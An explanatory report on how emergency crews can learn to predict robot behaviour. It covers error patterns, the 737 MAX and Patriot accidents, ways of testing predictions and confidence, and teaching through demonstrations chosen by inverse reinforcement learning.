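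- *How consistent the errors were.* In some versions Marvin failed on only 85 or 70 per cent of the objects that fitted the pattern, but never on any others. Players could still learn this, though with more difficulty. When Marvin failed on 85 per cent of the objects that fitted and 15 per cent of those that didn't, the share of players making the best choice stayed close to half.

Even a simple pattern took time to learn. One player faced a Marvin that failed on every small circle. She first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and realised only after about 45 rounds that colour was irrelevant. A fire crew can't risk dozens of serious mistakes to learn a robot's weaknesses, so somebody has to find the pattern and teach it to them.

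These results probably make learning look easier than it is, because Bansal and colleagues removed the worst-performing quarter of workers, some of whom may have been trying and failing to find the pattern. The game also involved coloured shapes and small payments, with no robots or danger. Consistent errors should also be easier to learn with robots, but the size of the effect may differ. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) points out that little research has compared different patterns of AI error.

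A fire service may be better off with the less reliable of two robots. Suppose one robot fails on 10 jobs in 100, always on wet metal stairs, and its crew foresees nine of those failures. Another fails on only 6 in 100, but at unpredictable moments, and its crew foresees none. The first robot surprises its crew once and the second six times. If foreseen failures do little harm because the crew sends a person or another machine instead, the first robot is the better choice.

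People who understand a failure can sometimes prevent it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which researchers planted failures in the AI. One version stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom-left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. A player who understood this rule could lure the enemy out of that quarter and keep using the AI. Similarly, a crew that knew its robot stalled after narrow gaps could give it a destination well beyond the gap.

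Such knowledge is useful only while the pattern lasts, and a software update can change it even when the robot becomes more accurate overall.

### Where an accurate model adds little

A better mental model helps little when errors have minor consequences and are easy to see. On the last course in Brisbane, one operator's team and the matching autonomous team each found all 16 objects. An operator who predicted the robots badly but left them alone would have done just as well there.

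Sometimes a rule or a barrier can replace the prediction. If nobody may enter a corridor until the robot's power is off, a firefighter at the door doesn't need to predict which way the robot will turn. Such a rule is often the better solution for people who rarely meet the robot, because one rule is easier to remember than how several machines behave. It won't work where a rescuer has to share the corridor with a moving robot.

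People who understand a system better also don't necessarily check it more closely. *From Use to Oversight* describes an experiment in which 48 people wrote a cover letter with an AI assistant that occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. People who had learned how the assistant worked understood it better than those who had learned only what it did, but they also found it more usable, and their letters contained more grammatical errors.

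Finally, knowledge is of little use to someone who lacks the time or means to act on it. Two cases outside robotics, one involving a new airliner and the other an air-defence system, show how this can happen. In both, the machine's design was as much to blame as what people knew about it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a new automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how false readings from that sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total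 of 346 people.

The captain of the Lion Air flight had more than 5,100 hours on Boeing 737s, and the first officer had more than 4,200. But neither the aircraft's manual nor the crew's training mentioned MCAS, according to the Indonesian investigators quoted in HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. Like operator A in the invented example, the pilots knew the routine behaviour well but were unprepared for the rare case that mattered most.

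The same aircraft had survived the same fault a day earlier. As MCAS pushed the nose down, a third pilot in the spare cockpit seat recognised what was happening. He told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. He presumably hadn't read about MCAS either, since the manual didn't mention it, but knowing what the switches did was enough. He also wasn't flying the aircraft, so he may have had more attention to spare.

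Afterwards the captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches, so the next day's crew didn't have the most useful information about their aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the crew lost control. A crew working with a robot could make the same mistake by freeing it when it gets stuck and going off shift without recording how they did it.

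Missing training and missing information both contributed to the Lion Air crash. Better training might have saved the aircraft, but MCAS would still have depended on one sensor and could still have activated repeatedly. According to Business Jet Traveler, the House investigation also found that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed didn't work on about 80 per cent of the MAX fleet. It found too that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation, compared with the four seconds assumed in federal guidelines.

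With that design, the pilots' knowledge was the last defence against a single faulty sensor, and every crew would have had to apply it within seconds while other alarms were sounding. In *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), an Indonesian investigator says that all nine contributing factors had to occur together for the aircraft to crash. The nine include the reliance on one sensor and the incomplete log, so by that account correcting either would have prevented the accident. But a second sensor would also have protected crews who had never heard of MCAS.

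### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* recounts how Patriot batteries shot down an American and a British fighter during the invasion of Iraq, killing three crew members. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, investigated Patriot's performance. The system had classified one fighter as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile.

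Patriot did its main job well, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The task force counted eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same period, more than 4,000 for every missile. Patriot operated largely automatically, and its operators had been trained to trust the software. The task force considered that design suitable for a heavy missile attack but poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft.

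If the system had, hypothetically, mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms and nine correct warnings. Nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong, even though it had classified 99.99 per cent of the friendly flights correctly. An operator who had learned only that the software was very accurate would have trusted those warnings far too much.

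Unlike the Lion Air crew, the Patriot operators had training in how far to rely on the automation, but for conditions different from those they faced. They needed to know that the software could mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, and that friendly aircraft would vastly outnumber missiles. The task force said it often had too little data to establish exact causes, so nobody can say whether this knowledge would have saved either aircraft.

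The design problems would have remained. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Links to other radars and command posts were so weak that a battery could be, in the task force's words, "very much alone". An operator who doubted a warning would have had few ways to check it, and waiting too long could have let a real missile through. The task force recommended giving operators more control, and said this would require new software and displays as well as new training. It also called for safe corridors for returning aircraft and repairs to the identification system.

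## Measuring whether people can predict a robot

The Lion Air pilots had thousands of hours on Boeing 737s, and the Patriot operators had been through their training, but neither the hours nor the training showed whether they could predict what the automation would do in a rare situation. To find out whether its crews can predict a robot, a fire service has to ask them what the robot will do and compare their answers with what it does.

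Such a comparison measures objective understanding, which is how well people's predictions or answers match the robot's real behaviour. Subjective understanding is how well people believe they understand the robot. According to *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, researchers usually measure subjective understanding with a questionnaire, but measuring objective understanding requires a task that tests people's knowledge. The questionnaire is easier to write, which makes it tempting to use instead of the test.

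### What to ask

In a prediction test, people say what they expect the robot to do in a situation they haven't seen before. For the robot in the apartment block, a question might be: "The robot is on the second floor with 60 per cent battery and has just lost its signal. Where will it be in five minutes?" The situation has to be new because someone who has watched the robot turn back at a staircase could answer from memory, without knowing why it turned back.

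An examiner can also ask directly about the robot's rules and sensors, for example, at what battery level it turns back. These questions are easy to mark, and the instructor can see from a wrong answer what to correct. But a person may know two rules and still not know which one the robot will follow when the battery runs low just as the signal fails.

People can also predict the robot correctly for the wrong reason, which a written explanation may reveal. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) asked 25 of the people learning to predict two simulated robots to explain their answers. Fifteen reasoned mainly about the robot's trade-off between penalties and rewards, and they generally predicted it better than the others. This is weak evidence, because no more than four people used any other style of reasoning. Explanations are also harder to mark than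 predictions. Two people who sorted the same 72 explanations agreed on 78 per cent of them.

Another option is failure prediction, in which people predict when a system will be wrong. A search crew might name the rooms where the robot is likely to miss a survivor.

A multiple-choice score has to allow for guessing. If a share *k* of people know the answer and everyone else picks at random from *n* options, the expected score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*. Rearranging gives

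*k* = (*s* − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)

A score of 60 per cent suggests that half the group know the answer if the question has five options, but only a fifth if it is yes or no.

### Near misses and serious errors

Marking predictions right or wrong treats all mistakes alike. Regret is a finer measure: the reward of the robot's best course minus the reward of the course a person predicted. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, used it to score predictions of a simulated delivery robot. The robot loses 1 point for each move and 3 points for each patch of mud it crosses. (It can also gain points by recharging, which the example below leaves out.)

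Suppose the robot can reach its destination by three routes.

| Predicted route | Mud patches crossed | Reward | Right or wrong | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 moves | 0 | −8 | Right | 0 |
| 6 moves | 1 | −6 − 3 = −9 | Wrong | 1 |
| 4 moves | 3 | −4 − 9 = −13 | Wrong | 5 |

The robot takes the eight-move route. A right-or-wrong test marks both of the other predictions wrong, but the second has five times the regret of the first.

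In this example, regret also reflects how wrong a person's mental model is. Someone who thinks the robot loses between 1 and 2 points for crossing a patch of mud will predict the six-move route, while someone who thinks it loses less than 1 point will predict the four-move route. The robot actually loses 3 points, so the first person is closer.

A test with a single map can still miss a large error. Someone who thinks the penalty for mud is 20 points will also predict the eight-move route and get a perfect score. To catch this mistake, the test needs another map, on which avoiding one patch of mud takes four extra moves. The robot will cross the mud on that map, but this person will predict the detour.

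Narayan recorded both scores, because a right-or-wrong mark can be too coarse to show how much people have learned. But regret is measured in the robot's points, so it doesn't account for harm to people. If two corridors are equally good for the robot, predicting the wrong one adds no regret, even if a firefighter is standing in the one the robot takes. A fire service therefore also needs to weight errors by their consequences for the crew, as in the comparison of operators A and B. Regret also requires a reward function, which a robot that follows hand-written rules may not have.

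### Confidence and correctness

A wrong prediction is more dangerous when people are sure of it. A firefighter who wrongly thinks a robot has stopped may ask the operator if unsure, but will probably walk past the robot if certain. A test can measure this confidence by asking people how sure they are of each answer.

The Brier score, which forecasters use, is one way to grade these predictions. It is the square of the difference between a person's stated probability of being right and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Suppose two firefighters wrongly predict that the robot will stop, one of them 90 per cent sure and the other 55 per cent sure. The first scores 0.9² = 0.81 and the second scores 0.55², or about 0.30.

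Examiners can also group answers by confidence and check how many in each group were right. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) gave 100 people explanations of how a program was playing Ms. Pac-Man and asked which of four goals the program was pursuing. Across the four types of explanation, people who said they were very confident were right only about 37 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

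People's confidence was a better indicator of their accuracy with some explanations than with others. When they watched a video of the program playing from a similar position, they were right in 31 per cent of their "unconfident" answers and 60 per cent of their "very confident" ones. When they read a description of the program's next move, their "very confident" answers were right only 21 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

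A test that records both confidence and correctness can also show whether an explanation has made people more accurate or only more sure of themselves. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked people to predict a language model's yes-or-no answers to altered versions of a question and to rate their confidence in each prediction from 1 to 5. People predicted more accurately when they could read the model's explanation of its original answer, even though earlier studies suggest that such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

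### Five weeks beside a patrolling robot

Those experiments were short and used programs on a screen. *Dynamics of Mental Models* (Gebellí, Garell and colleagues, 2025) followed 31 nursing staff who worked alongside a real robot for five weeks. The robot patrolled day and night in a rehabilitation unit for mostly elderly patients. It sent an alert to the staff's phones if it detected a person on the floor, a patient standing alone or a door that should have been open. Over the five weeks it travelled more than 78 kilometres and entered rooms 7,656 times.

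The staff filled in a questionnaire before a hands-on tutorial, right after it, and then weekly. The questionnaire had six multiple-choice questions about the system, such as what the robot does after a closed-door alarm and how it detects a standing person. For each answer, staff rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and said where their knowledge came from. The researchers collected 105 questionnaires and converted both correctness and confidence to scales from 0 to 1.

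Nineteen people answered both before and after the tutorial.

| | Before the tutorial | After the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Taught features: correctness | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Taught features: confidence | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Untaught features: correctness | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Untaught features: confidence | 0.16 | 0.41 |

These four increases were all statistically significant except the one in correctness on untaught features (p = 0.37). So the tutorial made people more confident about features it hadn't covered, without clearly improving their knowledge of them.

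Even the score of 0.42 for taught features overstates what people knew, because each question had five options and guessing would score about 0.2. By the formula above, a score of 0.42 suggests that only about 28 per cent of answers came from people who knew the right one, minutes after a tutorial in which they had used the system themselves.

The researchers then used 67 questionnaires to look at how understanding changed with use, which they measured by the hours each person had spent logged in to the robot's app. They also reclassified the questions, because staff could now learn some answers by watching the robot or pressing a button in the app for an explanation.

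For features that people had a chance to learn, confidence rose with hours of use (r = 0.62), but correctness did not change significantly (r = 0.10, p = 0.42). For features they had no chance to learn, confidence also rose (r = 0.30), while correctness fell (r = −0.40, p < 0.001). Gebellí and colleagues suggest that the robot worked differently from how people intuitively expected, and that nothing corrected their guesses. This explanation fits the fact that staff often gave "I guess it" as the source of answers they were moderately confident in.

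The researchers compared questionnaires from people who had worked near the robot for up to a week with those from people who had done so for at least a month. The second group was more confident and its answers were about as correct, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

The study has several weaknesses. An average of only 15 people answered each round, and not always the same people, because of holidays and shift changes. The 67 questionnaires came from at most 31 people, but the researchers treated them as separate data points when calculating the reported correlations, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence. Logged-in hours are also a rough measure of use, as the researchers acknowledge.

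The questions themselves are a bigger problem. As printed, the two questions on taught features both ask what happens after someone presses the "I handle it" button in the app, and their options are almost identical. The researchers may have meant the first to be about a colleague pressing it and the second about pressing it oneself. Either way, the rise from 0.13 to 0.42 shows that people learned about a button on a phone, but it is little evidence of whether they could predict the robot's movements.

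The fall in correctness is also based on very few questions. According to the paper's table, only the two questions about how the robot detects standing people and closed doors could still count as unlearnable for staff who had worked with it, though the text gives a slightly different list. Anyone who had asked for a relevant explanation moved out of that group, so the heavy users who remained may have been the less curious ones. This could produce a negative correlation even if using the robot never made anyone's understanding worse.

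The finding that people can grow more confident without knowing more is better supported, because it appears both after the tutorial and with hours of use. So a fire service should be wary of treating months of work beside a robot as proof that a crew can predict it.

### Why ratings cannot certify a crew

After a training day, instructors often ask people whether the training was useful and whether they understand and trust the robot. The answers are a poor measure of whether people can predict the robot, though they can reveal a confusing briefing or a robot that crews will refuse to use.

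In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) tested whether people who find a system predictable are better at predicting it. They showed 200 people 20 decisions by a program that labelled restaurant reviews as positive or negative, asked them to predict its decisions on new sentences, and then measured how predictable they found it. The correlation between perceived predictability and correct predictions was close to zero (r = 0.05), but there was a modest positive link in a statistical model that adjusted for trust and other factors. In the same model, people who trusted the program more made fewer correct predictions.

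People who saw the importance of each word as a heatmap rated the program as more predictable than people who saw the same information as a bar chart, but they predicted it no better. When the researchers added random noise to the program's decisions in other versions, people's predictions became significantly worse, but they didn't rate the program as less predictable. If crews reacted the same way, a fire service couldn't tell from their ratings that a software update had made its robot erratic.

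Schuff and colleagues suggest that people relied on their own sense of whether a review was positive and mistook this for knowledge of the program. Experienced firefighters could easily make the same mistake with search robots, since they already have firm ideas about how to search a building.

Ratings can also miss real improvement. When Lee and colleagues adapted their teaching to each learner's mistakes, regret was 43 per cent lower than with fixed demonstrations, but people's ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly. In pilot trials, Narayan noticed that people often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. A crew might therefore give a low rating to an exercise that corrected a dangerous mistake.

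### A test before deployment

A readiness test should consist mainly of predicting what the robot will do in new situations. Most questions should cover rare cases in which a mistake could injure someone or lose the robot. For the apartment-block crew, these would include lost contact, a handover of control and a jammed track.

A few questions on each rare case are not enough to certify one person. Someone who gets a quarter of lost-contact questions wrong still has about a 6 per cent chance of answering ten in a row correctly (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056), and someone who gets a tenth wrong has about a 35 per cent chance. Combining the results of a whole crew gives a better estimate of whether the training works, though it can hide one person's misunderstanding.

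The test should also put people under time pressure and give them a second task. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, found that situation awareness fell by about 20 per cent as workload rose in a task with unmanned inspection vehicles. Schuff and colleagues found that people who took longer over their predictions tended to be right more often. They may only have been trying harder, but the finding is another reason not to assume that people will predict as well at a fire as they do in an untimed test.

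Medical research suggests that time affects how much people rely on an AI. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI in emergency medical services, cites studies in which people relied more on an AI's suggestions when they had little time to observe it first. People who had enough time to decide after receiving a suggestion evaluated it better and followed it less blindly. The paper also notes that acute stress can help or harm performance, depending on how a person appraises the situation, so an instructor can't predict performance under stress by subtracting a fixed amount from a score earned in a quiet classroom.

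*An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025) offers a model for a more demanding test. Participants looked for victims and had to get a robot to an endpoint within a time limit, while answering questions in a parallel task. The researchers recorded how many victims participants found, how fast they reacted to changes and how far their accuracy on the parallel task dropped. The researchers did not measure whether participants could predict the robot, but an examiner could add questions about what it will do next.

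Trainers can use the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which they pause the exercise, hide the screens and ask responders what is happening and what will happen next. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of earlier reviews, identifies SAGAT as the most thoroughly validated method, although the supporting evidence may not be fully independent. Military testers have no agreed standard for measuring situation awareness, and *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) calls for one.

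In one possible question, the screen goes blank and the crew member has twenty seconds to say where the robot will be in two minutes, how sure they are as a percentage, and what they would do next. The last answer shows whether a wrong prediction would have led to a harmful decision. The examiner can then identify errors that were both confident and dangerous, which warrant retraining even if the overall score is high.

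The crew should take the test again later, with new situations so that they can't just remember the answers. Narayan retested people after 24 to 36 hours. People who had practised only by predicting the robot got slightly fewer answers right than before, while people who had also explained their reasoning or corrected wrong examples got slightly more right. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and 9 of the 39 participants didn't return. The delay was also short for a fire crew that may not use its robot for months, so a fire service would do better to match the delay to the usual gap between deployments.

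No published study appears to have tested emergency responders' predictions of a real robot both under time pressure and again months later. A fire service that used such a test would have to set its own pass mark and check it against what happens in drills and on calls.

The test should also depend on a person's role. A firefighter who may only meet the robot in a corridor can take a much shorter test than its operator, but that test should include switching the robot off while wearing gloves.

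## Teaching a robot's behaviour through chosen examples and tests

When a crew does badly on a prediction test, the instructor has to decide what to show them next. Video of the robot at work is the easiest material to find, but most of it shows the robot doing what anyone would expect. Researchers have developed ways to pick the examples that teach people the most, and to choose each learner's next example based on their wrong answers.

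### Why random footage teaches little

In the invented comparison of operators A and B, the robot lost contact in 5 of 100 situations. An instructor who picked five clips at random from such a record would have about a 77 per cent chance of leaving out lost contact (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). Showing the whole recording might not help either. Amir and Amir point out in *HIGHLIGHTS* (2018) that people watching a long recording may give up early or stop paying attention, and so miss important moments.

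Even an attentive viewer learns little about a robot's policy from routine footage, because many different policies would produce the same footage. Footage of the apartment-block robot in a building where it couldn't get stuck is one example. To find out which policy a robot has, a crew needs to see it in a place where the possible policies would make it act differently.

### Early rules for choosing clips

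Amir and Amir wrote a program that picks clips by how much the robot's choice of action matters at that moment. It calculates the importance *I* of a situation *s* as

*I*(*s*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*(*s*, *a*)

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the robot's estimate of its total future reward if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then follows its usual policy. The formula for importance subtracts the estimate for the worst action from the estimate for the best. In an open corridor, a robot might estimate 12 points whether it keeps left or right, so the importance is 0. At the top of a staircase, it might estimate 12 points for stopping and −80 for driving on, so the importance is 92 and the clip goes into the summary.

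In an experiment, 40 people watched short clips of programs playing Ms. Pac-Man and chose which program should play on their behalf. They picked the better player more often after seeing important moments than after seeing random clips or the opening of the game. The opening clips could mislead people, probably because the best program took more risks early on. A second experiment, with 48 people, tested a way of selecting important moments that also avoided near-identical clips. It helped people choose better than the original method did only when the two programs were almost equally good.

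*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) used a similar rule, which selects situations where the best action is much better than the average one. Sixty people learned about two programs that steered a car in a simulator, one slightly worse than the other. Some people saw ten of these critical situations for each program, some saw random situations, and some watched a minute of continuous driving. Only the people who had seen critical situations were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse program than from the better one. But they were less inclined than the other groups to take control from either program.

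Both rules rely on the robot's own estimates, so they can leave out a danger that those estimates miss. If a search robot's software attaches no penalty to driving close to a casualty, it will rate that situation as unimportant and never show it. Huang and colleagues suggest that viewers can treat such a gap as a warning. In one of their earlier experiments, with the game Pong, however, people who saw a set that lacked an important situation did not trust the program significantly less. Viewers probably notice a wrong action more easily than a missing clip.

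Clips of important moments are still a common baseline. *From Actions to Words* (2025) compared its written summaries of a program's behaviour against them. Behaviour is harder to summarise when there are several robots. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) warns that showing each robot's most likely actions separately may mislead people about what the robots will do together.

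These experiments tested whether people could choose the better program or tell when to take over. A crew waiting outside a building also has to predict where the robot will go, and knowing how the robot weighs one outcome against another helps them do that.

### Working out a robot's priorities from its behaviour

*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017) proposed a training phase in which a driverless car would show people its most revealing behaviour, so that they could work out its priorities, such as whether it drove aggressively or defensively. Lee and colleagues' teaching method also relies on people's ability to infer a robot's priorities from its behaviour. Engineers call this inverse reinforcement learning because the person infers the reward function from the robot's actions, whereas a robot in ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and learns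 how to act.

Suppose a learner expects the robot to take one route and it takes another. The robot always takes the route with the highest total reward, so its route must score at least as well as the one the learner expected. In symbols,

**w** · (**μ**<sub>robot</sub> − **μ**<sub>expected</sub>) ≥ 0

- **w** is the list of weights the learner is trying to work out, one for each feature that affects the robot's reward. In the delivery game, the features are patches of mud crossed, battery recharges and moves.
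- **μ**<sub>robot</sub> counts how often each feature occurs on the robot's route.
- **μ**<sub>expected</sub> counts the same features on the route the learner expected, which is the best route according to the learner's current guess about the weights. This is the counterfactual, the course a learner might wrongly expect the robot to take.
- The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching number in the brackets and adding the results.

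The full definition of each count is **μ** = E[Σ γ<sup>*t*</sup> **φ**(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>)]. The sum runs over the steps *t* of a route, and the routes for both counts start from the same place. **φ**(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>) lists the features present at step *t*, γ is a number from 0 to 1 that can make later steps count for less, and E is the average over anything random. If nothing is random and γ is 1, as in the example below, **μ** is a simple count.

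Each possible set of weights is a point in space, and the inequality rules out every point on one side of a flat boundary, leaving a half-space. Each demonstration can add another inequality, and the true weights must lie in the region that satisfies all of them.

Behaviour can reveal only the ratios between weights. If an engineer multiplied every weight by ten, the robot would drive exactly as before.

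### Two demonstrations with mud

The delivery robot from the discussion of regret loses 1 point for each move and 3 points for each patch of mud. Suppose a learner knows that the robot loses points for moving but doesn't know how much mud matters. Let *m* be the penalty for one patch of mud, as a multiple of the penalty for one move.

On the first map, a patch of mud lies on the direct route, and the robot goes around it. Its route has one fewer patch of mud and two more moves than the direct route, so the difference between the counts is (−1, 0, 2). The weights for mud and moves are −*m* and −1, so the inequality becomes *m* − 2 ≥ 0. A patch of mud therefore counts against a route at least as much as two moves do.

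After seeing this, the learner may think the robot avoids mud whenever it can. On the next map, the detour would take four extra moves, and the robot drives across one patch of mud instead. The difference is now (1, 0, −4), and the inequality becomes −*m* + 4 ≥ 0, so the robot treats one patch of mud as no worse than four extra moves.

The learner now knows that *m* is between 2 and 4. The true value is 3. That range is enough to predict the robot on many new maps, but not all.

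| New map | What the robot does | Can the learner predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| One patch of mud, or six extra moves | Crosses the mud (3 is less than 6) | Yes, because one patch costs at most 4 |
| Three patches of mud, or four extra moves | Takes the detour (4 is less than 9) | Yes, because three patches cost at least 6 |
| Three patches of mud, or eight extra moves | Takes the detour (8 is less than 9) | No, because three patches could cost anything from 6 to 12 |
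| A recharging point two moves out of the way | Goes to recharge (gains 3.5 points, loses 2) | No, because neither demonstration involved recharging |

The map with three patches and an eight-move detour would make a good third demonstration, since it would show that *m* is at least 8/3, or about 2.7. If the detour took ten moves, the robot would cross the mud, which would show that *m* is at most 10/3, or about 3.3. But because these examples require more arithmetic and a mistake on either map adds only 1 point of regret, they are worth teaching only if somebody could get hurt by standing on the wrong route.

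An instructor could tell the learner that the robot's penalty for mud equals that of three moves. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) argues that people may still struggle to work out the robot's behaviour from such numbers, especially when there are many of them. It cites a study by Sukkerd and colleagues suggesting that people understand a robot's policy better when demonstrations accompany the numbers. So demonstrations are probably most useful alongside a plain statement of the rule.

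### Why the most informative examples can teach less

A computer can search through thousands of maps for the few demonstrations that leave the smallest range of possible weights. These would be the best examples for a learner who reasoned perfectly. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) tested whether these examples are also best for people.

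In the first of two experiments, 54 people watched two or three demonstrations in each of three simple games and then predicted the best route on new maps. People who had seen the demonstrations calculated to be most informative got 61 per cent of routes right, compared with 65 per cent for moderately informative ones and 67 per cent for the least informative. The differences weren't statistically significant. People tended to rate the demonstrations with the highest calculated informativeness as less informative than the others.

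The researchers suggest that people couldn't absorb so much information at once and might have benefited from some repetition. In the second experiment, 108 people each watched five demonstrations per game. Going from easy demonstrations to hard ones worked no better overall than going from hard to easy, but removing clutter and changing as little as possible from one map to the next did help. With such demonstrations, people got 45 per cent of the hardest predictions right, compared with 31 per cent when the maps were cluttered and dissimilar. An instructor could apply this by showing a robot at the same doorway twice, with one change that alters its decision.

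No group in the second experiment got even half of the hardest predictions right, although the demonstrations contained enough information to work them out.

One reason may be that some people remember what the robot did and copy it in situations that look similar, instead of inferring weights. Two coders read 47 comments from participants and judged that 25 to 27 resembled inference and 7 to 9 resembled imitation. One participant wrote of the squares that stood for mud, "It seems they should be avoided, but not always." Someone who knows only this can't tell which squares the robot will avoid next.

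Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, found that people reason differently in different contexts, and that choosing examples to suit their reasoning can improve their performance. For people who reason by imitation, an instructor would do better to show many typical situations than a few near the robot's decision boundaries. Crews probably include both people who reason this way and people who don't, so a single set of clips is unlikely to suit everybody.

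### Choosing examples that contradict the learner

The results were also poor because of how the computer measured the information in a demonstration. It compared the robot's route only with routes that differed by a single action and then continued as well as possible. On a map with mud, one such route avoids the mud at first and then drives through it later. No set of weights would produce that route, so learners are unlikely to expect it, but the computer still counted ruling it out as informative.

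In their 2022 study, Lee and colleagues compared the robot's route with routes that a learner might really expect. Their program works as follows.

1. It draws a sample of beliefs that the learner could still hold about the weights.
2. For each map, it calculates the route that a learner with each of these beliefs would expect.
3. It compares those routes with the robot's route and works out which beliefs the difference would rule out.
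4. It shows the demonstration that would rule out the most, removes those beliefs and starts again.

A learner who has seen the robot make a two-move detour around mud might believe that the robot treats crossing mud as being as bad as 2.5, 5 or 9 extra moves. Another two-move detour would teach this learner nothing, since all three beliefs predict it. If avoiding the mud takes four extra moves, a learner who believes the value is 5 or 9 expects a detour, so seeing the robot drive through the mud rules out both values.

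The researchers tested this with 216 people and three games. On the hardest predictions, people who had seen the surprising demonstrations were right 44 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for people taught by the older method. On the easiest predictions they were right less often, 83 per cent of the time compared with 90. The overall difference was not significant, and people found that the surprising demonstrations took more effort to follow.

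Comparing the groups suggests that teaching in stages can avoid the loss on easy predictions. Some people learned about two features at a time, for example mud and moves, then recharging and moves, before learning about all three together. People shown surprising demonstrations in this order got 91 per cent of the easy predictions right, about as many as with the older method, compared with 75 per cent for those shown surprising demonstrations without it. The ordered version took the most mental effort, and its small lead on the hardest predictions wasn't statistically significant. Still, an instructor with a similar choice has good reason to teach one trade-off at a time.

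The same calculation can rank test questions by difficulty. A question is easy if most of the beliefs a learner might hold lead to the right route, and hard if few do. People correctly answered 86 per cent of the questions ranked easy, 71 per cent of the medium ones and 40 per cent of the hard ones. An examiner could use this ranking to check that a readiness test doesn't consist mostly of questions that a badly mistaken crew would get right.

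### Keeping track of what a learner believes

The 2022 program chose examples as if every learner had drawn the right conclusion from each earlier demonstration. In practice, a learner may look away or misread the map, and the program then bases every later example on a belief the learner doesn't hold. The 2024 method of Lee and colleagues uses test answers to correct the program's estimate of what the learner believes.

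It does this with a particle filter, a technique for tracking something that can't be observed directly. Each particle is one possible belief about the weights, with a score for how likely the learner is to hold it. After a demonstration, beliefs that fit what the robot did keep their full score, while the others lose more the worse they fit. No belief is ruled out completely, because the learner may have misunderstood the demonstration.

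This simplified example has only four particles. Every belief that conflicts with the evidence falls to a tenth of its weight, and the program then rescales the weights so that they add up to 100 per cent, apart from rounding. The last column shows the weights after the learner wrongly predicts, in a test, that the robot will cross a patch of mud to save two moves.

| Learner thinks one patch of mud costs | At the start | After the two-move detour | After the robot crosses mud to save four moves | After the wrong answer |
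|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 25% | 3% | 5% | 32% |
| 2.5 moves | 25% | 32% | 45% | 32% |
| 3.5 moves | 25% | 32% | 45% | 32% |
| 6 moves | 25% | 32% | 5% | 3% |

Before the test, the learner very probably had roughly the right idea, so the program would have moved on to another topic. The wrong answer makes sense only if the learner thinks the robot's penalty for mud is smaller than its penalty for two moves, so that belief becomes much more likely again. The next example should therefore show the robot avoiding mud.

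The real program uses many more particles and tracks all three weights at once. It occasionally replaces unlikely beliefs with new ones close to the likely ones. If the learner's answers contradict its estimate of the learner's beliefs badly enough, it starts the estimate again.

### Lesson, test, correction and remedial example

The program teaches in a loop.

1. **Lesson.** The learner watches a few demonstrations about one trade-off, such as mud against moves.
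2. **Test.** The learner predicts the robot's route on a new map, which looks different from the demonstrations and contains more distractions. If the answer is right, the next lesson begins.
3. **Correction.** After a wrong answer, the learner immediately sees the robot's route next to the predicted one.
4. **Remedial example.** The program works out which trade-off would explain the mistake and demonstrates it on a map with little else on it.
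5. **Further tests.** The learner tries another new map. If that answer is also wrong, the program continues with tests and corrections, but no more demonstrations, until the learner gets the point right.

The loop relies on two ideas from education research. Examples should be slightly beyond what a learner already understands, and people learn from taking tests as well as from studying.

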